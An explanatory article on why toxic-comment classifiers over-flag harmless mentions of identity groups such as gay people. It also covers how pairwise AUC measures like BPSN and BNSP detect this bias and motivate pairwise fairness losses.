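# Pairwise fairness losses against identity-term bias in toxic-comment classifiers

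## Toxicity classifiers and the errors they make on identity terms

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely people are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. News sites and forums use the scores to remove comments or to decide which ones a moderator reads first. Many of these classifiers give high scores to harmless comments that mention gay people, Muslims or other groups that attract a lot of abuse. One way to reduce this error is to train the classifier with a pairwise fairness loss, which compares comments two at a time.

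### From a comment to a decision

The common definition of toxicity comes from researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse and censorship. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". Because this definition depends on how readers react, several people rate each comment, and the classifier learns to predict their ratings. Its input is usually only the comment's text, so the score doesn't take into account who wrote the comment, to whom, or in reply to what.

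The classifier reduces the text to one number, the logit, which can take any positive or negative value. A standard formula, the sigmoid function, turns the logit z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a logit of 1.5 becomes 0.818, and a logit of −1.5 becomes 0.182. This probability is the toxicity score. A higher logit always gives a higher score, so sorting comments by logit or by score puts them in the same order.

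The meaning of the probability depends on the labels. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained classifiers for personal attacks on Wikipedia with two kinds of label. Classifiers trained on the raters' majority vote estimated the chance that most raters would see an attack, while those trained on the share of raters who saw one estimated that share. Training on shares also predicted the majority's view slightly better, probably because shares distinguish a comment that all ten raters considered an attack from one that only six did.

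Before a classifier's scores can be used to remove comments, someone has to choose a threshold, and every comment that scores at or above it counts as toxic. A comment that scores 0.818 counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.7 but harmless at 0.9. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's public scoring service, and describe thresholds such as 0.7 as ad hoc and often unreported.

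### The usual training loss

During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier so that its probabilities fit the labels. A loss function measures the misfit, and the usual one is binary cross-entropy. For a comment with label y (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) and predicted probability p, the loss is

L = −y · ln(p) − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

The sentence "I am a gay man" is harmless, so y = 0 and only the second term counts. If the classifier gives it a logit of 1.5, the predicted probability of toxicity is 0.818 and the loss is −ln(0.182), or about 1.70. With a probability of 0.10, the loss would be 0.11. The formula also works when the label is the share of raters who called a comment toxic. If seven in ten did, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7.

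The slope of this loss with respect to the logit is p − y. In the example it is 0.818, so a training step lowers the logit. The further the probability is from the label, the harder the step pushes the logit. Training minimises the average loss over all comments. Binary cross-entropy is a pointwise loss because each comment's term in that average depends only on its own score and label.

### False positives, false negatives and the sentence "I am a gay man"

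Once a threshold is in place, a classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless comment that it flags, and a false negative is a toxic comment that it lets through. The corresponding rates are

false positive rate = flagged non-toxic comments / all non-toxic comments

false negative rate = missed toxic comments / all toxic comments

Raising the threshold can only lower the first rate or leave it alone, and can only raise the second or leave it alone.

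A classifier's false negative and false positive rates can look fine overall and be bad for one group. Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments, 80 of them toxic, and its classifier flags 60 of the toxic comments and 46 of the other 920. The false negative rate is 25% and the false positive rate is 5%. If 50 of the harmless comments mention gay people and 12 of those are flagged, the false positive rate is 24% for those comments and about 4% for the remaining harmless ones. The classifier still gets 93.4% of all comments right, so overall accuracy alone doesn't reveal the difference.

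*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines the terms for such comparisons. The subgroup is the set of comments that mention a given identity, and the background is all the comments that do not. Comments are grouped by what they mention, not by who wrote them, so a straight woman's comment about gay marriage belongs to the gay subgroup.

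An identity term is a word that names a group of people, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "black". Identity-term bias is a shift in a comment's toxicity score caused by the mention of the group rather than by any toxicity in the comment. Dixon and colleagues define it as a classifier performing better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. The standard example is the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues report that early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave it an unreasonably high toxicity score, and they trace the error to training data in which "gay" appeared far more often in toxic comments than in other comments.

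Whom the bias harms depends on how a site uses the scores, and Dixon and colleagues treat the bias and its harm as separate questions. If the site deletes everything above a threshold, people find it harder to write about being gay. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner, while people who didn't use the word wait longer. If the moderators publish comments in batches, the bias may not harm any commenter.

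Automatic removal worries most researchers. In their survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) warn that it can sideline the groups that moderation is supposed to protect. The harm can also extend beyond comment sections, because developers of large language models have used toxicity scores to filter their training text. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of text by and about LGBTQ people and in African-American English. Over-flagging a dialect is a related but distinct problem, since a comment in African-American English need not name any group.

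### Errors in the other direction

A classifier can also miss abuse aimed at a group. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Jigsaw's service under-detects hate against marginalised groups, especially when the hostility is implicit and recognising it takes background knowledge. Members of these groups may therefore have their harmless comments removed and still see abuse aimed at them.

The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) shows both errors on real comments. A classifier trained without any correction reached 92.2% accuracy on average but caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam. Part of that failure is unrelated to identity, because toxic comments are a small minority of the data and the classifier was weaker on them in general. A second version was therefore trained to balance the loss on toxic comments against the loss on non-toxic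 ones. The table converts its reported accuracies into error rates.

| Group the comment mentions | Non-toxic comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Female | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| LGBTQ | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 7.4% | 30.8% |
| Muslim | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Other religions | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Black | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 26.6% | 21.2% |

The classifier is almost four times as likely to flag a harmless comment that mentions Black people as one that mentions Christians, but it is more likely to miss a toxic comment that mentions Christians. We would expect this pattern if mentioning race raised the scores of all comments and mentioning Christianity lowered them. The row for White people is nearly the same as the row for Black people, so any explanation has to account for both.

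The classifier flags 24% of harmless comments about LGBTQ people as toxic, yet it misses toxic ones as often as it does for comments about women. If it only gave comments about LGBTQ people higher scores, it would miss fewer toxic ones, so it probably also has more trouble telling toxic from harmless comments within this subgroup. However, the subgroup's figures vary by about four percentage points between training runs, and *WILDS* does not establish how much of any gap comes from the comments themselves. For example, raters may disagree more often about comments on some groups, which would make those labels noisier.

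### Two datasets

Most of the research relies on two collections of English comments. The older one comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Wulczyn and colleagues extracted 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015 and had crowd workers judge a small part of them, with at least ten workers per comment. Only about 1% of comments in a random sample are attacks, so the researchers added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. About 17% of the added comments were attacks. Agreement among the workers was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

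A companion release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, holds more than 100,000 comments that several raters each judged toxic or healthy. Dixon and colleagues trained on 127,820 talk-page comments and tested on another 31,866, of which 9.6% were toxic. They had no human labels for which groups a comment mentions, so they used a hand-made list of 51 identity terms. They tested for bias on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ...".

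Civil Comments is much larger and fills that gap. Its comments come from a commenting plugin of the same name. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the plugin ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 until 2017, when the company shut down and made its archive public. Jigsaw then paid for new labels. Borkan and colleagues describe 1.8 million comments, which raters labelled "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) notes that ten people rated a typical comment and more than 100 rated some of them. The published toxicity value is the share of raters who found the comment toxic. About 8% of the comments count as toxic.

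Raters also labeled about 450,000 of these comments for the identities they refer to, choosing from a list that covers gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Raters catch references that a word list would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". According to their labels, 28% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic, over three times the overall share.

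Two features of Civil Comments affect how well results on it generalize. First, Jigsaw used earlier models to select some of the comments for identity labelling, so that raters would see identity content often. The labelled subset is therefore not a random sample of the dataset. Second, raters judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to, so a sarcastic reply or a quoted insult may have a label that someone who had read the thread would dispute. No training loss can correct such labels, because every loss takes them as given.

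Published results also come from different splits of the data. TensorFlow's identity subset and the *WILDS* version each contain 448,000 comments, but TensorFlow's test set has 21,577 comments and the *WILDS* test set has 133,782. *WILDS* also keeps all comments on a news article in the same set, so that classifiers aren't tested on discussions they were trained on.

### The Perspective API

The Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, is behind much of this history. Websites send it comments and receive a toxicity score between 0 and 1 for each, free of charge. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw scaled the scores against an artificial dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such comments are toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without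 version numbers that users could pin. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number above the toxic threshold fell by 49%.

As of early December 2026 the service still runs, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help with migration. No single successor has replaced it. Contributors to *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, recommend general-purpose language models instead.

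Hartmann and colleagues review the specialised options and find none adequate. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on the datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, including Civil Comments, and its developers warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two language models with public weights, take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy defines toxicity. Identity terms therefore remain a problem after the end of Perspective, and the two datasets are still available to anyone who wants to train a better classifier.

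### The idea of pairwise training

Binary cross-entropy is computed separately for each comment, so a classifier can reach a low average loss and still score "I am a gay man" above a real insult that names no group. Pairwise training compares the scores of a toxic comment and a harmless one, such as these two, and adds a penalty if the harmless one scores higher. The penalty pushes the toxic comment's score up and the harmless comment's score down.

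The choice of pairs determines which error the training corrects. Pairing an insult that contains no identity terms with a harmless mention of a group targets false positives. Pairing abuse aimed at a group with a harmless comment that mentions no group targets false negatives.

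## How a classifier learns that an identity term signals toxicity

In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used as training data, the word "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. More than half of the comments with this word are labeled toxic, so a classifier that fits those labels will give the word a high weight.

### How often identity terms appear in toxic comments

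Dixon and colleagues looked for the same imbalance in other identity terms. The last column of the table shows the first percentage divided by the second.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
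| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

The ratios for rare terms are rough, since the figure for "heterosexual" comes from two or three toxic comments.

Multiplying a term's ratio by the overall share of toxic comments gives the toxic share among comments with that term. About 9.7% of the training comments are toxic, so roughly 58% of those containing "gay" are toxic. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) reports 55%, compared with 9% for comments without the word.

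*Wiki Talk Comments Toxicity Prediction*, a tutorial for the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization library, groups the terms by topic. Only 1.3% of the comments contain a term for sexuality, and 37% of those are toxic. The other three topics are slightly less toxic than the dataset as a whole: 9.2% for race, 8.6% for religion and 7.7% for gender identity. The counts include false matches because the tutorial searches for strings of letters, not whole words, so "trans" also matches "translation" and "cis" matches "decision". These false matches probably explain why 5.3% of comments are counted as about gender identity, while Dixon and colleagues found "transgender" in only 0.02%. "Straight" also matches "straightforward", so the true toxic share for sexuality is probably above 37%.

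From these counts, we would expect a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments to be biased mainly on terms for sexuality. The *WILDS* classifier, trained on Civil Comments, instead flagged harmless comments about Black and White people most often. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched Civil Comments for text patterns associated with the toxic label, and several of these were lists of racial terms that included both "black" and "white". If any mention of race is associated with toxicity in this dataset, that could explain why the error rates for the two groups are so similar.

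### From word counts to a higher score

A classifier that only checks whether a comment contains "gay" shows how the imbalance becomes a score. Its logit is

z = b + w · x

where x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. Binary cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares, 9% without the word and 55% with it. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so

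b = ln(0.09 / 0.91) = −2.31

b + w = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

w = 0.20 − (−2.31) = 2.51

The word "gay" adds about 2.5 to the logit, which multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by about 12. "I am a gay man" gets a score of 0.55, so it counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5.

Real classifiers also use the rest of the comment. If "gay" still added 2.5 to the log-odds, a comment that would otherwise score 0.10 would score 0.58. The increase is probably smaller on average, because many toxic comments with "gay" also contain insults, and training assigns part of the weight to those.

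The extra comments made around the time users were blocked make the dataset more toxic than Wikipedia itself, but this doesn't necessarily exaggerate the weight. Adding toxic comments raises both the 9% and the 55%, but the difference in log-odds stays the same as long as "gay" is as common in the added toxic comments as in the other toxic comments.

### Why harmless mentions do not correct the weight

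For one comment, the slope of the loss with respect to w is (p − y) · x. Comments without the word have x = 0, so the many harmless comments that never mention gay people have no direct effect on the word's weight.

Suppose 100 of those comments include 55 toxic and 45 harmless ones, and training starts with w = 0, so that each has a predicted probability of 0.09. Each toxic comment contributes 0.09 − 1 = −0.91 to the slope, and each harmless one contributes 0.09. The totals are −50 and +4, so training raises the weight. As the weight rises, each harmless comment contributes more to the slope. At w = 2.51, each harmless comment contributes 0.55 and each toxic one −0.45, which gives totals of +24.75 and −24.75. The weight stops changing there, even though all 45 harmless comments have a predicted probability of 0.55. The classifier has improved by the measure that training uses, because the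 average loss on the 100 comments has fallen from 1.37 to 0.69.

A neural network can do better than this because it can give "gay" one effect in an insult and another in a neutral sentence. Dixon and colleagues point out that their networks were capable of using context this way but had too little data to learn to do so. If few training comments resemble "I am a gay man", treating the word as toxic everywhere adds very little to the loss. A large network may also memorise the few harmless examples it has. Once their predicted probabilities fall close to 0, these examples stop lowering the word's weight, but new harmless comments still get high scores.

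The problem is worse for short comments. Toxic comments on Wikipedia tend to be short, so a five-word comment containing "gay" has two features associated with toxicity. For this reason, Dixon and colleagues balanced the data by length as well as by term when they added harmless text to the training set to correct the imbalance.

### Why overall accuracy barely suffers

Among 20,000 Wikipedia comments, about 100 contain "gay". At a threshold of 0.5, the one-word classifier flags all 100 as toxic, including 45 that are harmless. Correcting those 45 errors would raise accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points. Ignoring the word would lower accuracy slightly, because the classifier would avoid the 45 false positives but miss 55 toxic comments.

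Full-sized classifiers show the same pattern. The network that Narasimhan and colleagues trained without any correction had an AUC of 0.97, so it scored a randomly drawn toxic comment above a randomly drawn non-toxic one 97% of the time. But when it ranked comments containing "gay" against comments without the word, its most common mistake was to score a non-toxic comment that contained it above a toxic one that didn't. In the TensorFlow tutorial, the false positive rate was under 2% overall but much higher for comments about sexuality.

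In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on another 20,000. Its overall error rate was 5.35%, but the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for comments that mention White people than for comments that mention no identity. Only 276 test comments mentioned White people, so the extra errors added less than 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

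### Do trained classifiers depend on these words?

An imbalance in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. To test whether one does, Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model rewrite comments to remove a pattern, such as words for sexual orientation, and a second check that each comment still deserved the same label. Then they compared the classifier's scores before and after the edit. A human reviewer looked at 50 of the edited Civil Comments and agreed that 49 still deserved the same label.

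Removing the terms for sexual orientation lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 49 percentage points in a classifier built on the language model BERT, and by 48 points in one built on its successor, RoBERTa. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by about 66 points. These figures are upper limits, because an edit usually removed several suspicious patterns from a comment at once. The terms for sexual orientation also passed a stricter test on the BERT classifier that left the other patterns in place, so that classifier does depend on them, although their own effect is less than 49 points.

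### Annotators' judgements

Labeling errors can strengthen the association. If raters label harmless comments about gay people as toxic, a larger share of the comments containing "gay" is labeled toxic, and training gives the word more weight. Dixon and colleagues describe a separate cause, which would produce the bias even if every label were correct.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had three groups of American raters label the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one, the control group, as neither. Five raters from each group judged every comment on a four-point scale. For about 12% of comments, the average rating of the African American or LGBTQ group differed from the control group's by at least one point. About 71% of those comments mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the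 comments on which the groups agreed.

The LGBTQ and control raters disagreed completely on some comments. All five LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, considered it toxic to call homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. Four of the five control raters, but no LGBTQ rater, objected to a sarcastic comment that mocked Christians for rejecting gay neighbours. A classifier trained only on the control group's labels would learn to pass the first comment and flag the second.

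Across all comments, these differences mostly cancel out. The control group's odds of choosing a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, and its difference from the African American group was not statistically significant. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found less balanced differences. People outside a group rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than the group's members did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic. Choosing raters by identity would therefore change many individual labels, but it might not make a classifier more lenient towards every group.

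A rater's identity may also be a poor guide to the rater's views. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research in which annotators who held more racist beliefs tended to be more lenient towards anti-Black language and harsher on African-American English. Of the annotator characteristics in *Who and What?* (2026), only attitudes to the comment itself, such as whether the annotator wanted it removed, predicted ratings in all three splits of the data. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because wanting a comment removed is close to considering it toxic.

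The choice of raters affects the classifier. Goyal and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on each group's labels. A comment supporting gay marriage got a toxicity score of 0.52 from the control group's classifier and 0.12 from the LGBTQ group's. The LGBTQ group's classifier also did better on HateCheck, a set of test sentences about hate speech, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.75. It did worse on the Civil Comments test set, with 0.87 against 0.90, but ordinary raters labeled that set, so part of the gap may reflect disagreement about what is toxic.

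### Learning from biased labels

Developers often have many cheap labels and few careful ones. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato simulated this with Civil Comments in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021). They trained neural networks to imitate the human raters but stopped early, so that the networks made more mistakes and were more biased against some groups than the raters were. The networks then labeled 95% of the training comments, about 879,000, while the other 46,000 kept their human labels.

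The researchers compared several ways to train on this mixture. Training on everything and then again on the human labels gave the best AUC, 94.9%, compared with about 94.2% for training on the human labels alone. To measure bias, they paired harmless comments, one that mentioned an identity and one that didn't, and checked which the classifier scored as more toxic. With no bias, each would score higher half the time. The comment that mentioned an identity scored higher in 67.7% to 68.2% of pairs, whatever the training method.

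The classifier trained only on human labels was the least biased, but by less than a percentage point. Most of the measured bias was therefore present in the human-labelled data, and correcting the network-generated labels could not have removed it. The experiment can't separate biased human judgement from the imbalance in word use, since both are part of that data. People's labelling mistakes may also follow a different pattern from those of the networks used in the experiment.

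### Pretrained language models

Developers build most current classifiers by taking a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text and fine-tuning it on labelled comments. The model may associate some groups with hostility even before fine-tuning. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested BERT models of several sizes by having them complete prompts about 50 identity groups. Larger models tended to produce more negative completions, and models trained on unmoderated web text produced more negative completions than models trained on Wikipedia.

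Researchers disagree about how much bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tested one classifier on Wikipedia comments and another that predicts occupations from biographies, and found that the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in bias. But changing the associations in that data affected only models without pretraining, and only occasionally, so correcting the data may not be enough to correct a pretrained model. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) argues that earlier studies that found pretraining bias had no effect are inconclusive, because they measured that bias with unreliable template sentences.

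Better pretraining doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Ravuru and Srivastava found RoBERTa no better than BERT on the group it handled worst. Large language models also react to identity terms. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four of them as hate-speech classifiers on hateful sentences in which only the targeted group changed. All four had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% on the full test, but changing the group reversed the verdict for 0.9% to 10.5% of the sentence templates, depending on the model. These reversals are failures to recognise hate, so they don't measure how often the models flag harmless mentions.

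### Removing identity from the training data

If the association comes from comments that mention identities, training without those comments might prevent it. Bikkanur and Zorian tested this on Civil Comments in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019). They added up each comment's identity labels, which run from 0 to 1 for each group, and kept only comments with a total below 0.25. They trained one BERT classifier on 360,975 of these comments and another on an equally large unfiltered set.

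Overall AUC was almost the same, 0.973 with the filter and 0.970 without it. The table shows the AUC for three kinds of comparison, first for the unfiltered training set and then for the filtered one.

| Group | Toxic and harmless comments, both about the group | Toxic background and harmless comments about the group | Toxic comments about the group and harmless background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian | 0.861 → 0.817 | 0.870 → 0.944 | 0.973 → 0.927 |
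| Black | 0.866 → 0.837 | 0.850 → 0.913 | 0.977 → 0.955 |
| Muslim | 0.870 → 0.870 | 0.880 → 0.953 | 0.975 → 0.938 |
| Christian | 0.938 → 0.927 | 0.936 → 0.973 | 0.973 → 0.935 |
| Female | 0.937 → 0.927 | 0.955 → 0.954 | 0.959 → 0.960 |

For most groups, the filter improved the result in the middle column, meaning that harmless mentions were less likely to score above toxic background comments. But the classifier became worse at recognising abuse aimed at the group, and usually worse at telling toxic from harmless comments about it. Bikkanur and Zorian conclude that a classifier needs comments about identities in its training data. The results support this for detecting abuse, but removing those comments also reduced false positives.

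The filter probably missed some identity mentions, because raters had labelled only about 450,000 comments for identity, yet the paper counts more than 1.1 million as mentioning none. The experiment also removed whole comments. Deleting only the identity terms would keep more training data, but phrases such as "same-sex marriage" would still reveal the group, and the classifier could no longer identify the target of a hostile comment.

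### When the word is real evidence

Some of the word's influence is justified. If all we know about a Wikipedia comment is that it contains "gay", 55% is the right estimate of the chance that it is toxic. People often use the word as an insult, and in "that's so gay" it is the only objectionable word. In other comments it identifies the target. "Keep them away from our children" is hard to judge until we know whether "them" refers to gay people or to stinging insects.

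The word's influence on the score is an error when the rest of the comment is enough to show whether it is toxic. Nothing in "I am a gay man" is hostile, so the word "gay" should not raise its score. A classifier that uses context poorly will raise it anyway, because on average the word helps it predict the label. Many comments are less clear, and for these a site has to decide whether to use a statistical pattern that improves accuracy but whose mistakes harm people who write about being gay.

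Reducing an identity term's influence can also make a classifier less accurate on toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT classifiers with a method that discounts whatever a simple model can predict from a chosen list of patterns. For all eight groups, the classifier trained with a list of mainly identity-related patterns was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than the classifier trained with a list of insults.

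## Measuring the bias by comparing pairs of comments

A classifier's error rates depend on its threshold. In *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (2023), Yao, Lin and Yang point out that a classifier can be fair at one threshold and unfair at another. Researchers therefore often measure identity-term bias by checking how a classifier ranks pairs of comments.

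### AUC as a share of correctly ranked pairs

Because AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment outscores a random non-toxic one, we can compute it by pairing every toxic comment in a test set with every non-toxic one and counting the pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher:

AUC = correctly ranked pairs / (toxic comments × non-toxic comments)

A pair with tied scores counts as half correct. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means some threshold perfectly separates toxic comments from harmless ones.

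Suppose a test set has eight comments with these scores:

| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Subgroup | 0.95 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

Four toxic and four non-toxic comments make 16 pairs. The classifier ranks 15 of them correctly, so its AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. In the other pair, it gives a toxic background comment a score of 0.6 and a harmless subgroup comment a score of 0.7. No threshold gets all eight comments right, because a threshold of 0.7 or lower flags the harmless comment and a threshold above 0.6 misses the toxic one.

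AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change it, even though many more comments may then exceed a site's threshold.

### Four kinds of pair

Narasimhan and colleagues sort the pairs into a matrix by the group of the toxic comment and the group of the non-toxic one. With one subgroup and its background, the matrix has four cells, and each cell holds the share of its pairs that the classifier ranks correctly. The example gives these values:

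| | Non-toxic background | Non-toxic subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic background | Background AUC: 4/4 = 1 | BPSN AUC: 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Toxic subgroup | BNSP AUC: 4/4 = 1 | Subgroup AUC: 4/4 = 1 |

The abbreviations BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") and BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") come from Borkan and colleagues, who call toxic comments positive and non-toxic ones negative. Bikkanur and Zorian, who removed comments about identities from the training data, reported subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC for each group.

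A low BPSN AUC means harmless mentions of the group score too high, so they are likely to become false positives at many thresholds. Slides from a Jigsaw talk, published by the conference organiser Data Council, show a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today," which would rank it above every insult with a lower score. A low BNSP AUC means abuse mentioning the group scores too low, which makes false negatives likely. A low subgroup AUC means the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments about the group poorly.

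The overall AUC is a weighted average of the four cells. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) shows that a cell's weight is the share of toxic comments that belong to its row's group times the share of non-toxic comments that belong to its column's group. In the example, every weight is 1/4. In the Wikipedia training data, "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.23% of non-toxic ones, so the BPSN cell has a weight of 0.97 × 0.0023, or about 0.2%. If the cell's value fell from 1 to 0.5, the overall AUC would fall by about 0.001.

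BPSN AUC doesn't have this problem because all of its non-toxic comments come from the subgroup. A subgroup's size and its share of toxic comments don't shift the measure up or down, though a small subgroup makes it less precise.

Each cell is an average over comments. In the example, the harmless subgroup comment with a score of 0.7 ranks below half of the toxic background comments, and the one with a score of 0.3 ranks below all of them. These values, 0.5 and 1, average to the BPSN AUC of 0.75. Kallus and Zhou recommend checking the individual values because a few extreme errors can produce the same average as many small ones.

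### Why subgroup AUC is not enough

If a classifier adds the same amount to the logit of every comment that mentions a group, the order of those comments stays the same, so the subgroup AUC doesn't change, however large the shift. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The comments with "short" score much higher than the others, whether or not they are toxic. AUC is 0.93 within each of the three groups but only 0.79 when all the comments are combined.

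A formula from Kallus and Zhou shows how a shift affects the other two measures. Suppose the logits in each cell follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, toxic comments average d higher than harmless ones, and mentioning the group adds δ. Then

subgroup AUC = Φ(d / (σ√2))

BPSN AUC = Φ((d − δ) / (σ√2))

BNSP AUC = Φ((d + δ) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With d = 3, σ = 1 and δ = 1, subgroup AUC is 0.983, BPSN AUC is 0.921 and BNSP AUC is 0.998. BPSN AUC falls by much more than BNSP AUC rises, because BNSP AUC was already close to its maximum.

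### Pinned AUC

Dixon and colleagues first tried to measure such shifts with one number per identity term, the pinned AUC. They combined a sample of comments containing the term with an equally large sample of all comments and computed AUC on the mixture. In their simulation, pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words, so the lower value identified the affected group.

In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), the same research group reported that pinned AUC can hide bias when the share of toxic comments varies between groups. Pinned AUC is another weighted average of the four cells, with weights that depend on those shares.

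The effect can be large. Suppose the cells have the values from the example, the subgroup is a tiny part of the data, and 9% of background comments are toxic. If 9% of subgroup comments are toxic too, the BPSN cell has a weight of 25% and pinned AUC is 0.94. If 55% are toxic, as with "gay" on Wikipedia, the weight falls below 5% and pinned AUC rises to 0.99. The classifier is just as likely to rank a harmless subgroup comment above a toxic background comment in both cases, but pinned AUC makes it look almost unbiased in the second. This is a serious flaw because groups that attract a lot of abuse are the most likely to have a high share of toxic comments.

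Dixon and colleagues avoided the problem in their own tests by using artificial sentences, half of them toxic. Real comments rarely have that balance, so Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with separate subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs. Using separate AUCs also keeps one kind of bias from hiding another.

### Average equality gaps

A shift can also be too small to push harmless comments above toxic ones. To measure it, Borkan and colleagues compare comments that have the same label:

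positive average equality gap = 1/2 − P(a toxic background comment scores above a toxic subgroup comment)

The negative average equality gap is the same calculation for non-toxic comments. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means that subgroup comments tend to score higher. In the eight-comment example, the toxic background comment scores higher in one of four pairs, so the positive gap is 0.25. No harmless background comment scores above a harmless subgroup comment, so the negative gap is 0.5, the maximum.

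The name comes from the equality gap, the difference between two groups' true positive rates at one threshold. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. If the rates are equal at every threshold, the positive average gap is zero. The average can also be zero when the rates differ, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. A zero average guarantees only that the rates are equal at one or more thresholds besides the extremes where the classifier flags everything or nothing.

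Borkan and colleagues tried all five measures on simulated scores:

| How subgroup scores differ from background scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much lower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and harmless closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
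| More spread out, no overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

In the first row, the shift barely affects the AUCs, but both gaps are close to their maximum. In the fifth row, all five measures look fine even though the subgroup's scores vary more than the background's. Whether that matters depends on how a site uses the scores. A threshold midway between the scores of toxic and harmless comments would still work for everyone, but a higher or lower one could produce more errors in the subgroup.

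The equality gaps can be large even when the classifier makes no ranking errors, so Borkan and colleagues treat them as weaker evidence of harmful bias than a low AUC.

### Cross-group AUC in risk scores

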